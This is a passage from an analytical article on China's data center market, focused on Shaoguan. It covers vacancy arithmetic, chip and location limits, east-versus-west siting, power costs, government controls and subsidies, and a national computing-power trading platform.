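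A city can have vacant data center space but lack the kind a customer needs. Suppose a city has 100 megawatts of data centers in shared halls with 4-kilowatt cabinets, and half of the capacity is vacant. An AI company wants 50 megawatts in one building, at 40 kilowatts per cabinet. The vacant 50 megawatts are spread across dozens of half-empty halls that can't power or cool such cabinets, so a landlord builds a new 50-megawatt building and leases all of it to the company. The city's vacancy rate falls from 50% to 33%, although the old halls are still half empty.

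Chips and location can also divide the market. A hall with enough power is useless to an AI company that can't get chips, and Everlyn and colleagues say that export restrictions limit the supply. A center full of chips may also stand idle if the chips don't run customers' software, or if its location makes responses too slow for them. Shaoguan has the location, but only its newer buildings have the power density, so its older halls could stay half empty even if the new ones fill.

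The total capacity is also in some doubt. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the official 13.73 million racks come to about 34 gigawatts, 10 more than SemiAnalysis counted. The firm may have missed small sites, and the official count may include capacity that exists mainly on paper. If tenants occupied 15 gigawatts, occupancy would be 63% using SemiAnalysis's total and 44% using the official one.

Shaoguan's reported orders are large compared with SemiAnalysis's figures for China. GDS and VNET, the two Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States, signed 1.3 gigawatts of orders from large customers in the first half of 2026. By November, Shaoguan's officials were reporting 3.5 gigawatts of orders for their city alone, equal to about a seventh of all the capacity SemiAnalysis found in China. That total is possible, because GDS and VNET won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's recent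 orders, which leaves room for other large deals. But Shaoguan would need firm contracts with several of the country's biggest customers to reach it.

### East or west

Irene and Nick argue that the national plan never moved computing to the remote west on the scale its name implies. In a 2025 CAICT ranking of provinces by their share of China's chips, the top two were Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, and Guangdong. Irene and Nick say most new data centers have been built on the outskirts of rich eastern cities, including in the cheaper parts of Guangdong beyond the Pearl River Delta. Shaoguan fits that description, although it is far out, 190 kilometers from Guangzhou.

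They also question how much cheap electricity is worth. For a 400-megawatt AI data center, their colleague Aqib Zakaria estimates that power makes up only about 5% of total costs over three years, because chips and construction cost so much more. The 60 or 70% that Chinese officials cite is power's share of operating costs alone. By Zakaria's estimate, a 20% cut in the price of power would save 1% of the total. This weakens the case both for leaving the Pearl River Delta for Shaoguan and for choosing Inner Mongolia over Shaoguan.

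Newer data on planned projects suggest a different pattern. *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, published by The Star in September 2026, cites BloombergNEF research showing that more than half of China's data center pipeline is in the north and northwest. The researchers expect that region to become the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028. Both accounts can be true if the east has most of the existing chips and the north gets most of the new ones. Not all of the northern sites are remote. Ulanqab, the Inner Mongolian city at the center of the article, is about 350 kilometers from Beijing.

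The northern projects compete with Shaoguan mainly for AI training, which can tolerate delay and so can be done wherever power and land are cheapest. Shaoguan's Huawei cluster, built mainly to train a very large model, does work that could also be done in Inner Mongolia. Shaoguan's location is an advantage only for inference and other work that needs quick responses.

### The government's response

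In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local governments kept proposing the same kinds of projects in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked at a meeting on urban development, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025). Shaoguan is less exposed to this criticism than most places, because the central government chose the city for a cluster.

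By then the National Development and Reform Commission had begun to review the whole sector. Reuters reported that the commission had tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20, 2025, and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. The commission also wanted evidence of an agreement with a buyer and a minimum rate of use for each project. Reuters counted more than 100 canceled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Large projects now need national approval before construction starts, according to BloombergNEF. The 20 gigawatts with delivery dates show that the controls haven't stopped the boom, but they may have changed who can build.

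In September 2025, Beijing told large technology companies to stop buying a reduced chip that Nvidia made for China. The domestic replacements use more power for the same work, and The Strategist reports that in November China began to introduce electricity subsidies of up to 50% for data centers that use them. The article treats the subsidies as further evidence of weak demand, but their timing suggests they were meant to offset the higher electricity costs. Shaoguan's Alibaba and Huawei clusters use domestic chips, but the article doesn't say which cities offer the subsidy. If only western provinces do, it could draw some AI clusters away from Guangdong.

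The most ambitious response is a national network to sell spare computing power. In 2025 the industry ministry was working with the three state telecom companies to connect data centers so that customers could buy capacity through one platform. Chen Yili, an engineer at CAICT, said that users would only need to specify how much computing and network capacity they wanted, regardless of the type of chip. His presentation gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power nationwide. Industry sources told Reuters that this would be hard because the centers use incompatible chips and the technology for moving work between them quickly is immature.

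CCPIT reports that by June 2026 a national trial platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities and could direct work to 110,000 petaflops of capacity. That is about 7% of the 1.59 million petaflops China had at the end of 2025, and capacity available on the platform has not necessarily been sold. CAICT reports sales for a smaller, local platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai. By 2025 that platform had pooled 3,555 petaflops and served 17 companies, with total sales of about 24 million yuan, or 1.4 million per company.

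If the national network succeeds, it could hurt Shaoguan as well as help it. The city's operators could sell idle capacity to customers in other regions, but companies in Guangzhou and Shenzhen could just as easily send their less urgent work to half-empty data centers in western China.
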